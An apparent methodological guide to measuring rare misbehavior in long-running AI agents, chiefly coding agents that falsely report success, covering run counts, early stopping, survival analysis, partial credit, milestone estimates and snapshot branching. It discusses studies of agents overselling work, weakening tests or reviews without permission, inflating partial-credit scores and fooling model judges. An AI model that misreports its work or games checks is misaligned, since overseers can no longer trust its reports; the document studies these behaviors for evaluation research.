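If an agent makes a false report in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing none in *N* runs is 0.98^*N*. This falls below 5% at *N* = 149, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 149 runs, which cost $14,900 and use 1,192 agent-hours. For any rare behavior, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by its rate. By the same rule, if 100 runs contain no false report, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. An agent with a 2% rate has a 13% chance of making no false report in 100 runs.

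Seeing a behavior once is weak evidence of how common it is. If 3 of the 149 runs end in a false report, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.4% to 5.8%.

Measuring an improvement takes far more runs. Suppose that the extra sentence in the instructions lowers the rate from 2% to 1%. To detect this with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each arm (with and without the sentence) is approximately

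(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The two arms would cost $460,000 and take 36,800 agent-hours, or at least 15 days with 100 agents working in parallel. With only 100 runs in each arm, the researcher would expect two false reports in the arm without the sentence. Even if the sentence eliminated false reports, chance could easily produce a difference of two against zero. Cheaper measurements can reduce the number of full runs if they track the same behavior closely enough.

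Grading errors further increase the number of runs needed. Suppose the grader catches every false report but also wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The measured rates are then about 3% and 2%, and the experiment needs about 3,900 runs per arm. A person can remove most of these errors by checking every flagged run, which is manageable when only 3% are flagged.

### Why late behavior is harder to study

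Let *r* be the chance that a run reaches the situation in which the behavior can occur (here, a broken test) and *b* the chance of the behavior once it does. A researcher needs about 3/(*rb*) runs to see the behavior. In the example, *r* is 40% and *b* is 5%, which gives 150 runs. If only 4% of runs reached the broken test, the researcher would need about 1,500 runs, costing $150,000, even though the agent's chance of misreporting the failure once it got there would still be 5%.

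Most of this money pays for hours that are irrelevant to the question. About 60 of the 149 runs contain the broken test, and each of those has about two hours left when the test fails, so only about 120 of the 1,192 hours, or 10%, are informative. Saving a run when the test fails and branching from that point avoids paying for the other hours again.

The waste grows quickly if the situation arises only after many successful steps. With a 0.25% chance of failure per step, 47% of runs get through 300 steps, but only 8% get through 1,000. Studying the same behavior at step 1,000 would take almost six times as many runs as at step 300, each more than three times as long.

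Even if the analysis is restricted to runs with a broken test, detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 such runs per arm, and producing them takes about 2,250 full runs. The restriction can also introduce bias. If the extra sentence leads the agent to run its tests earlier and fix the easy failures, the runs that still get stuck will contain harder problems than those in the other arm. The researcher should therefore report how often runs got stuck in each arm, as well as the rate of false reports among the stuck runs.

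### Base rates in real coding work

The example's 2% is close to the rate one study found in real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session for overselling (making the work sound more complete or better checked than it was) and for monitor evasion (weakening a test or review without permission). A second model challenged every verdict of severe misbehavior, meaning misbehavior that was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

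Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% and 0.0%, respectively. Milder cases were much more common in SWE-chat, at 32.9% for overselling and 12.8% for monitor evasion. The rate of overselling in an experiment would therefore depend heavily on the definition and setting chosen.

| Behavior | Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs per arm to detect a halving |
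| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any overselling, SWE-chat | 34.7% | 8 | 100 |
| Any overselling, Transluce's sessions | 5.7% | 52 | 790 |
| Severe overselling, SWE-chat | 1.8% | 165 | 2,600 |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's sessions | 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 |

At $100 a run, the comparison in the last row would cost $9.4 million. A researcher could study mild overselling for about $20,000, but an instruction that reduces overselling might have no effect on outright fabrication.

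These rates are averages over all sessions, including many in which the behavior could not occur, such as those where nobody asked for a review that the agent could evade. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half the total, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules. A researcher who copied that user's set-up might see evasion far more often than in 1.9% of runs.

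Such clustering also affects how to divide runs among tasks. Suppose the coding agent makes false reports in 4% of runs on half of all repositories and never on the others. The average is still 2%, but only 2% of the variance lies between repositories, compared with two thirds in the METR-like example. Ten runs on each repository are then almost as informative as the same total number of runs, each on a different repository, because the variance of the estimated rate is only 18% higher. With 100 runs on each repository, the variance is three times as high as it would be if every run used a different one. If all the runs use one repository, the result applies only to that repository, however many runs there are.

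More data would not make every comparison reliable either. In SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 62% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. That gap is too large to be chance, even with so few sessions. But people used the two models for different work, so Transluce warns that the comparison is unreliable. Finding out which model oversells more would require giving both the same tasks.

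## Stopping runs early

The simplest way to save money on a long run is to stop it early. Late turns cost the most, so stopping the eight-hour coding run at hour five would cut its cost from $100 to about $53. But the cut-off can change the measured rate of a behavior, and even which of two models looks more capable.

### What to limit

A researcher can limit a run's turns, tokens, cost or hours. Each limit stops some agents sooner than others.

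| Limit on | Agents it favors |
| --- | --- |
| Turns | Those that do a lot of work in each turn |
| Tokens | Those that reason briefly and keep a short history |
| Cost | Cheap models, and those with low cache-read prices |
| Hours | Fast models, and systems that run several agents at once |

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of coding agents, the time limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs on one set of tasks but 0.3% of a smaller model's. Faster servers could therefore raise the larger model's score even if the model wrote no better code.

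A limit on hours especially favors systems with many agents. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that a system with 15 agents working in parallel used a billion tokens in 15 hours, while the same system with one agent took 98 hours. They therefore compare systems by tokens. But token counts can leave out most of the cost. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents' experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs.

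The researcher also has to decide what to record when a run reaches the time limit. Recording a zero is common, but it can reverse a result. In *JevSpawn* (2026), agents played the puzzle game 2048. Without a deadline, allowing 108 rounds instead of 36 raised the average score from 315 to 1,102. With a 300-second deadline and a score of zero for unfinished games, 85% of the 108-round games timed out and their average score was 125. Giving credit for what the agent had finished avoids this problem. It doesn't help when measuring a behavior such as false reporting, because a run that stops before the final report can't be classified as honest or dishonest.

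### Whether the agent knows

An agent that knows it has four hours may work differently from one that expects eight. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents chose different strategies when they could see their remaining budget. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 26 engineering tasks under stated time limits, ranging from 1/128 of the full limit to the full 4 to 18 hours. The Claude models stopped on their own after about the same share of the time, whatever the limit. The limit could also change how well an agent did even if it never ran out of time.

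The first four hours of an eight-hour run are not the same as a four-hour run. To learn what happens by hour four of a long job, the researcher should give the agent the full eight-hour limit and stop it at hour four without warning. The researcher should state a four-hour limit only to learn how the agent handles a four-hour job. METR recommends telling agents their budget when the aim is to measure their best performance within it.

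Agents can also help decide when to stop. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how much more budget they needed and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stopping early saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. This is useful in a capability experiment, but a safety researcher who did the same would discard the runs in which the agent is stuck.

### Stopped runs as censored data

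Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event of interest happens. The standard example is a patient who leaves a medical trial alive. An agent that hits a token limit at hour four is similar, since the researcher knows only that it hadn't misbehaved by then.

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a run gets to time *t* without misbehaving. A plot of *S* against time is called a survival curve. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates it from a mixture of complete and censored runs. At each time *tᵢ* when some runs misbehave, let *dᵢ* be the number that do so and *nᵢ* the number still under observation just before. Then

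*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all *tᵢ* ≤ *t*.

Suppose a researcher makes 20 runs with a token limit.

| Time | Runs under observation | Misbehave | Hit the limit | Estimate of *S* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Hour 4 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Hour 7 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 × 9/10 = 0.81 |

The simple rate of misbehavior is 3/20, or 15%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 1 − 0.81, or 19%. It is higher because one in ten of the runs that continued past hour four later misbehaved, and the method in effect applies that rate to the eight stopped runs. This adds 0.8 to the three observed cases, and 3.8/20 is 19%.

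With so few runs, the correction is much smaller than the uncertainty. Greenwood's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 40% here. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies this formula to agents.

Runs that end by themselves need different treatment. If the eight runs had finished their task at hour four and reported it honestly, they could not have misbehaved later, so the correct rate would be 15%. Treating them as censored would make the estimate too high.

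*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies these methods to 84,540 runs of a 20-step game. At each step the agent could take a small reward and end the game, or keep waiting for a larger one, and 17.6% of runs ended with the small reward. All the others lasted until step 20, so the correction makes no difference to the final rate. The methods were still useful for studying when agents took the small reward. The paper estimates the hazard, which is the chance that an agent takes the small reward at a given step if it has not yet done so. A rising hazard means that the agent becomes more likely to take the small reward at each step as the run goes on, rather than just having more chances to take it.

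### When struggling runs hit the limit

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the stopped runs would have continued like the others. A token limit can easily break this assumption because it is more likely to stop runs that would fail, and those are also the runs most likely to produce a false report. Bai and colleagues found that agents tend to use more tokens on tasks they fail.

If half of the eight stopped runs would have misbehaved, the true rate is 7/20, or 35%, and the corrected figure of 19% is still far too low. Without any assumption about those runs, the rate among the 20 could be from 15%, if none of the eight would have misbehaved, to 55%, if all of them would have. Doing more runs doesn't narrow this range if the limit keeps stopping 40% of them.

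Letting a random sample of the stopped runs continue to the end helps the researcher estimate how many runs would have misbehaved. Suppose eight of 20 runs were stopped early and three of the other 12 misbehaved. If the researcher resumes four of the eight, chosen at random, and two misbehave, the estimate for all eight is four, which gives a total of 3 + 4 = 7 out of 20. Another solution is to draw each run's stopping time at random before it starts, so that the stop doesn't depend on how the run is going.

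The same problem can make a useless change look effective. Suppose the extra sentence in the coding agent's instructions makes the agent check more tests and use more tokens, but doesn't affect its honesty. A token limit might then stop 30% of the stuck runs before their final report, compared with 10% without the sentence. The measured rate of false reports would fall from 1.8% (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.05) to 1.4% (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.05), only because fewer stuck agents reached their final report.

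### The coding run stopped at hour five

If every run stops at hour five, the survival curve ends there, and no correction can extend it. A thousand such runs would cost about $53,000 and contain no false reports. By the rule of three, the researcher could be 95% confident that the rate over the first five hours is below 0.3%. Extra five-hour runs would lower that bound but would not help estimate the rate over the full run, which is 2%.

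Stopping at hour seven doesn't work either, because the agent writes its final report at the end. The researcher could interrupt at hour seven and ask for a report, but a report written on request after one hour of being stuck may differ from the one the agent writes after two hours, when it decides to finish.

Stopping only some runs is safer. At hour 6.5, the researcher could end the runs that have no failing test, since those agents have nothing to misreport. This saves about $25 on each of 60% of the runs, or an average of $15 across all runs. Some tests might still fail later, so a random tenth of the runs with no failing test should continue as a check.

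### Evidence that the cut-off changes conclusions

In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 25 tasks that involved improving the software used to train and run AI models. Each of the 150 runs lasted 12 or 24 hours, and the score at any moment was the best valid result so far. On a scale where one place in the ranking is worth 20 points, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 84.0 to 79.2 after a quarter of the time. By halfway, Claude led 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models stayed the same at the later checkpoints.

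Astra's early lead is about a quarter of a place per task, and each model ran each task only once, so the lead could be chance. OWE-Bench instead used a separate run for each time limit and found a similar pattern. Astra scored higher at short limits, but Claude Fable 5.2 won at the full limit by 54.6% to 44.2%. Together the two studies make it likely that short evaluations favor Astra.

Stopping Infrathon's runs halfway would have given the right overall ranking but missed other results. In the second half, 135 of the 150 runs improved their best score. Most gains were small, with a median of about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. A rule that ends runs when they stop improving would also have missed some of these gains, because 51 runs set a new best score after going at least a quarter of their budget without one. In one of them, Qwen 3.8 Flash's score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven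 hours and then rose to 8.58.

The study of stateless agents found a more complete reversal. Its system uses ordinary software to record what has been tried, and each agent starts with a fresh context instead of continuing a long conversation. On each of four programming tasks, the system trailed its best rival by 0.9 to 11.3 points after 175 million tokens but led by 0.9 to 6.8 points after 700 million. Each figure comes from a single run, but four reversals in the same direction are less likely to be chance than one.

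Zhang and colleagues also tested letting agents see all of one another's work. After an extra 100 million tokens, these agents' program was 5 to 11 processor cycles slower than the standard system's. After a full billion-token run, it was 224 cycles slower. They take this as a sign that the harm compounds. Part of the gap may instead arise because the shorter tests began from checkpoints that the standard system had produced, while agents in the full run could see everything from the start.

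A token limit can distort a measure of an agent's capability. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed limit stops the longest tasks first. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

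The effect of raising the token limit depends heavily on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised it on several well-known tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

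### One long run or several short ones

A researcher with a fixed budget could replace one long run with several short ones and keep the best result. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on six tasks. The best of four short runs scored slightly higher than one long run on small components (102.6% of the long run's score) but much lower on complete systems (77.3%).

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured where the advantage changes over. They used Elo ratings, the system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If all attempts are independent, the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), because the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them. The odds are *n* to *m*, so the lead is

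400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*).

With repeated sampling, ten times as many attempts therefore always gain 400 points. Liu and colleagues compared this with four agents working on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first improved faster than repeated sampling would, but at the largest budgets all four improved more slowly than it would. On one packing puzzle, the change came at 38 million tokens. The rule predicts that splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions should work best, and three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

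This may be because a long session commits the agent to its early choices. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent that had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 checks concerned syntax highlighting, and it passed no additional hidden tests. In two fresh sessions started from the same code, the agent looked at many more features and made progress within half an hour. This evidence comes from only one task and one resumed session.

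Short sessions can also end before an agent has had time to succeed. In *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write programs for robots, four of five models typically needed more time than a short session allowed to succeed for the first time. One long session beat the best of three short ones by 14.5 to 31.9 points for those models, and by 2.9 for the fifth.

These comparisons are about finding the best solution. Three fresh sessions may well produce better code than one long session, but they can't show how an agent behaves late in a long session.

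### Reporting the whole curve

Since the result depends on the cut-off, AISI and METR both argue for measuring performance across a range of budgets. METR writes an agent's score as a function *s*_A(*x*), where *x* is the amount of money, tokens or time used. An ordinary benchmark reports the score at a single value of *x*, which is enough if the curve is flat by then. If the curve is still rising, a single score doesn't show how much the agent would gain from a larger budget, and two agents' curves may cross.

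METR's expenditure horizon compares the agent's curve with a person's, *s*_H(*x*), and is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If the agent is better at every budget, the horizon doesn't exist. METR estimated it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of their effort suggested that people spend about $2,500 of labor on each 1% improvement. METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and the two weakest models had horizons of zero.

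The exact figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, just below GPT-5.5's $160. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR never spent that much on a run, so the last figure depends on how the agent would have performed beyond the end of its curve.

Noise can also create a rising curve. The best score so far never goes down, so a lucky measurement raises it permanently. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress until METR measured their final programs again and found no improvement.

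McFadyen and colleagues offer a test for whether a curve has levelled off. If *y* is the score in percentage points, the slope at the limit is

[*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

By one criterion, a model has plateaued when its score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, all six models were still improving faster than this at 10 million tokens.

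For a behavior, the equivalent curve is 1 − *S*(*t*), the share of runs that have misbehaved by each hour. The slope test is much less reliable for this curve. In the coding run, the curve stays at zero for almost eight hours and then jumps to 2%, so it would pass the test at hour five.

### Checks for choosing a cut-off

- Use the pilots to find out when the behavior becomes possible, as well as when it occurs. A few pilots can't locate this point precisely. If two of five pilots contain a broken test, there is still a one in three chance that the next broken test will come later than both.
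- Apply earlier cut-offs to runs that are already complete, and see whether the conclusion changes. *AlphaDiana* (2026) did this for four systems on reasoning problems. The ranking stayed the same in all eight comparisons, for every time limit that kept at least 99% of each system's accuracy. This works only for limits that the agents didn't know about.
- Report how many runs the limit stopped, separately for each model and each version of the instructions. A large difference means that the limit may explain the result.
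- Let a random sample of the stopped runs finish. If they misbehave more often than the runs that ended on their own, the limit is hiding part of the behavior.
- Give every agent in a comparison the same information about its limit.

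## Scoring unfinished work

Pass-or-fail grading gives zero to a run that hits its limit or gets a single part wrong. On hard tasks nearly every run ends in one of these ways, so the scores barely distinguish one agent from another. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks with a limit of 90 minutes each, and ten of the models completed none. With partial credit, only 31% of the 782 runs scored below 0.05, and 29% scored at least 0.5. Kimi K2.6 completed no tasks but scored 0.75 or more on five. Li and colleagues expect such near-misses to reveal progress before pass rates do.

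### Ways to give partial credit

Ordered milestones divide a task into stages that the agent passes one after another. A rubric lists requirements in any order and gives each a weight. If requirement *k* has weight *wₖ* and the agent meets it to a degree *rₖ* between 0 and 1, the score is

*R* = (sum of *wₖrₖ*) / (sum of *wₖ*).

In the simplest case, each test is a requirement, all the weights are equal, and the score is the fraction of tests passed. A language model can judge requirements that no program can check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in ordinary computer applications, combines these methods. It has about 27 checkpoints per task, and model judgments account for 12% of the total score.

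Writing a rubric for every task is slow. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had one model write checklists from each task's instructions and official tests before any scoring began. A second model, the judge, then marked each item as met, not met or undecidable from the log. Checklist scores matched people's judgments of which of two runs was better 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a single overall grade from the same judge. They also separated passing runs from failing ones somewhat better, though that difference could be due to chance.

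### When partial credit reverses a ranking

Suppose a task has four milestones. Agent A always completes the first two and never finishes. Agent B completes all four in 40% of runs and none in the rest.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four equal milestones | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Last milestone counts double | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last milestone counts triple | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0.40 |

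A wins with equal weights, even though only B ever finishes. If the last milestone counts *w* times as much as each of the others, A scores 2/(3 + *w*), which falls below 0.4 once *w* exceeds 2. A researcher who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner.

Which agent is better depends on the question. A may be more useful to someone who can take over halfway, but if the task is dangerous, only B can carry it out alone.

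Similarly, on OSWorld 2.0, when both models could take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). With 108 tasks, both gaps could be due to chance. But someone who saw only the partial scores would think the models were equally good at finishing work. Reporting the completion rate next to the average partial score avoids this mistake.

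### Multiplying milestone pass rates

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, used milestones to estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it almost never completes. Their milestone method multiplies the chance of passing each milestone, given that the agent has passed the ones before it:

P(success) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*Mₙ* | *Mₙ*₋₁).

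This gives the right answer for both agents in the example. Agent A never passes the third milestone, so its product is zero. Agent B's product is 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.4.

To measure the chance of passing each milestone, the researcher starts the agent at that stage with the earlier work already done, either by a person or in a previous successful run. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* gives an example in which an agent passes each of two milestones 1 time in 20, and so completes the task 1 time in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide almost no information about the second. Making 100 attempts at each milestone takes roughly the same resources as 100 full runs, and the variance of the estimated completion rate is about 9.5 times lower.

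The same team, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), tested the method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The method's 97.5% confidence interval contained the measured success rate on nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in order. When only the final answer mattered, the interval contained the measured rate on three tasks, and the estimates were generally too low.

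The method missed these successes because it counts only one route to the answer. An agent may complete milestones in a different order, skip one, or guess. In one task, the agent had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing its way past a step it had failed. In another, it solved a math problem in marathons per hour, while the milestone used kilometers per hour. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it.

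The estimate also depends on where the second stage starts. On the one task where the method failed even under strict grading, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor work. Starting the second stage from those seven gave an estimate that was too low. Starting from a person's solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, well above the true rate of about 1%. The team blames the low estimate on the poor quality of the seven solutions. But full runs that passed the first milestone would have contained similar work, so the larger problem may be the small number of starting points, because 100 attempts from seven starting points are not independent observations.

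Multiplying can also give too high an estimate. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that pass about 80% of milestones from clean starting points managed at most 38% in one continuous run.

### When every milestone attempt fails

If the agent fails every attempt at every milestone, its estimated chance of completing the task is zero, but the true chance may not be. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much risk such a record rules out when the agent can keep trying. The answer depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose the agent has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones and makes *B* attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task is about *Bpᵏ*. If it keeps its progress, the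 chance is about (*Bp*)*ᵏ*/*k*!, which grows much faster with *B*.

For example, suppose an agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, a researcher can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that bound for only 10 attempts. Agents on long tasks usually keep their files after a failure, so the 10-attempt figure is probably more realistic.

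Both figures assume there is no other route to the goal, which is where the milestone method went wrong in the 2024 tests. They also assume that the agent never does better in real use than from the prepared starting points. The milestone attempts don't test either assumption.

### Letting an expert choose the next step

When an agent could not get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-*N*. At each step the model produces *N* possible continuations, and the researcher sorts them from most to least probable. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number *i* on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

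1 / (*i*(*i* + 1)).

Even when the expert always picks the first continuation, the estimate halves at every step. After ten steps it is 1/1,024, although the agent may have needed no help. Adding trivial steps to a task, such as printing "hello world", lowers the estimate further. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true success rates. An expert can still lead an agent into rare behavior that a researcher wants to see, but the method cannot measure how often the agent would behave that way without help.

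### Points without progress

Partial credit often rewards easy early work. Li and colleagues limit this by giving little weight to simple public checks and most to hidden, harder ones. In an ordinary weighted rubric, an agent can also make up for a critical failure with easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how training can teach a model to do this. One alternative is to group related requirements and give credit for a group only if the agent meets every requirement in it.

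Some graders also give credit for work that the agent later undoes. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) compares pairs of runs that ended with the same requirements met. In one run of each pair, the agent tried to inflate its score, for example by completing a milestone and then reversing it. A grader that recorded the best progress at any point scored those runs an average of 0.25 higher than the other run in the pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had instructed the agent to look for such tricks, so the result doesn't show how often agents use them unprompted.

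Scoring only the final state removes this problem. It also allows for several valid routes, which is why OSWorld 2.0 checks its requirements in no fixed order. *ProCredit* (2026), a training method, reruns a task's checks after every turn and rewards the change in progress. If all turns count equally, the changes add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so completing a step and then undoing it earns no net reward.

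A better grader does not help if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training on a rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more than it penalized wordiness and factual errors.

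### Judges that reward appearance

Judges can mistake a convincing account for finished work. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning but left their actions unchanged, and model judges became substantially more likely to predict success. People also have difficulty telling whether a run succeeded. Qin and colleagues' human reviewers, who saw only the logs, rated passing runs 8.9 out of 10 and failing runs 7.9.

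*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five model judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Given one false claim of success and one true one, the best set-up ranked the false claim as more suspicious only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also rated honestly reported failures as more failure-like than false claims of success, although the agent had failed in both cases. Partial credit from such a judge would favor the agent that hides its failure, which is a serious problem for a researcher who studies false reports. The named judges include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better, but a researcher should check any judge against runs with known outcomes.

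The choice of judge can also change a ranking. In *Bank-World* (2026), Claude Opus had the highest average score on multi-turn banking tasks when a GPT model graded them, but Gemini led by 0.005 when Opus graded them. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. None of these gaps was statistically clear.

### Passing tests and doing the whole job

An agent's work can pass every test and still be unfinished, because tests cover only part of what a user wants. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge. Four had passed every test but still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting.

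A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The newest model dated from 2025, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so a current agent in normal use may do better. For an experiment on long coding runs, the finding supports reviewing a sample of passing runs as whole pieces of work.

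### Scoring early signs of misbehavior

An agent gets the same score whether it admits a failure or hides it, under both partial credit and pass-or-fail scoring. Subtracting points for a false report is a poor solution, because the agent can earn them back elsewhere. OSWorld 2.0 keeps harmful side effects separate from the task score. In one case, an agent pushed a repository to GitLab but leaked a secret access key in one of the repository's files.

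A researcher can apply the milestone method to misbehavior. In the eight-hour coding run, this means multiplying the chance that the agent gets stuck by the chance that it gives a false report once stuck. But the product leaves out false reports from agents that don't get stuck, such as an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran.

Another approach is to score an early warning sign. Suppose that in 10% of stuck runs the agent writes in its progress notes that the test is fixed, without having rerun it. Of these runs, 32% end in a false report, compared with 2% of the other stuck runs, which gives the example's overall rate of 5%. Detecting a halving in the rate of the warning sign takes about 430 stuck runs with the new instruction and 430 without it, compared with 900 of each to detect a halving in the rate of false reports.

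The saving is real only if the sign still predicts the act. If the new instruction halves the sign's frequency to 5%, and the rates of false reports with and without the sign stay at 32% and 2%, false reports fall from 5% to 3.5% (0.05 × 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.02), a drop of 30%. If the instruction only makes the agent write fewer notes, the sign becomes rarer but false reports don't fall.

The researcher therefore has to test the sign on complete runs. About 250 complete runs, costing $25,000, would include 100 stuck runs. On average, about three of the 10 stuck runs with the sign would end in a false report, as would about two of the 90 without it. That is enough to show a link between the sign and false reports but not to measure it well, since three out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The test runs should be different from the ones that suggested the sign, because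 a search through many possible signs will find some that fit by chance. Some should also use the new instruction, which may have changed the link.

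## Saving a run and branching from it

In the coding example, if the researcher saves a snapshot when the test fails, they can run the first six hours once and continue from that point many times. Each continuation, or branch, takes two hours, so trying a new instruction takes an afternoon instead of a day. But a restored run may differ from the original in ways that change the agent's behavior, and 15 branches from one snapshot provide less information than 15 separate runs.

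### What to save

A faithful restart depends on six things:

- The agent's context, including any compaction summaries.
- Files anywhere on the disk, since agents often install software outside the project folder.
- Running processes and their memory, such as a test server or a Python session with data loaded.
- Remote services that the agent has changed, such as a database or an issue tracker.
- The clock. If the researcher restores a run a week later, the agent may notice the jump in the date, and its logins may have expired.
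- Randomness. Programs that restart from a saved random seed draw the same numbers in every branch. The model's responses will usually vary anyway. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, used a coding agent that had no setting for the model's seed.

All the saved parts of a run must come from the same moment. If the files go back to turn 300 but a running process does not, the process may hold the contents of files that no longer exist. The safest time to save is between turns. Partway through a turn, the model has already chosen all its tool calls but only some of them have finished, so no context matches the half-changed files.

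### Replaying actions and copying files

The simplest method is to save a list of the agent's actions and replay them in a fresh environment. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, compared replay with loading a checkpoint to restore a task ten steps in. Replay took 15.7 seconds in a simulated phone environment and 11.3 in a desktop one, while loading a checkpoint took about 3 seconds in both. Replay can also diverge from the original run if a screen loads at a different speed. In the coding run, tools take 36 seconds of each turn, so replaying 300 turns would take three hours, longer than running the branch itself.

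Copying files avoids running the commands again. Akewar and Ranjan's system archives the project folder and the transcript, but leaves out version history, installed environments, build folders, running processes and open tool sessions. On average, saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds, restoring one took 9.7 seconds, and the compressed archive was 14 megabytes.

SPROUT, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, built for training coding agents, saves the whole disk:

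1. Each run gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly.
2. The scaffold carries out the model's tool calls one at a time and forbids background processes. When the turn ends, nothing that the agent started is still running, so everything that must survive is on the disk.
3. The system saves only the parts of the disk that changed during the turn, and pairs them with the agent's context up to the last tool result.
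4. To create a branch, it starts a new microVM from the saved disk and loads the matching context. Each branch writes its changes to a separate layer, so branches can't affect one another.

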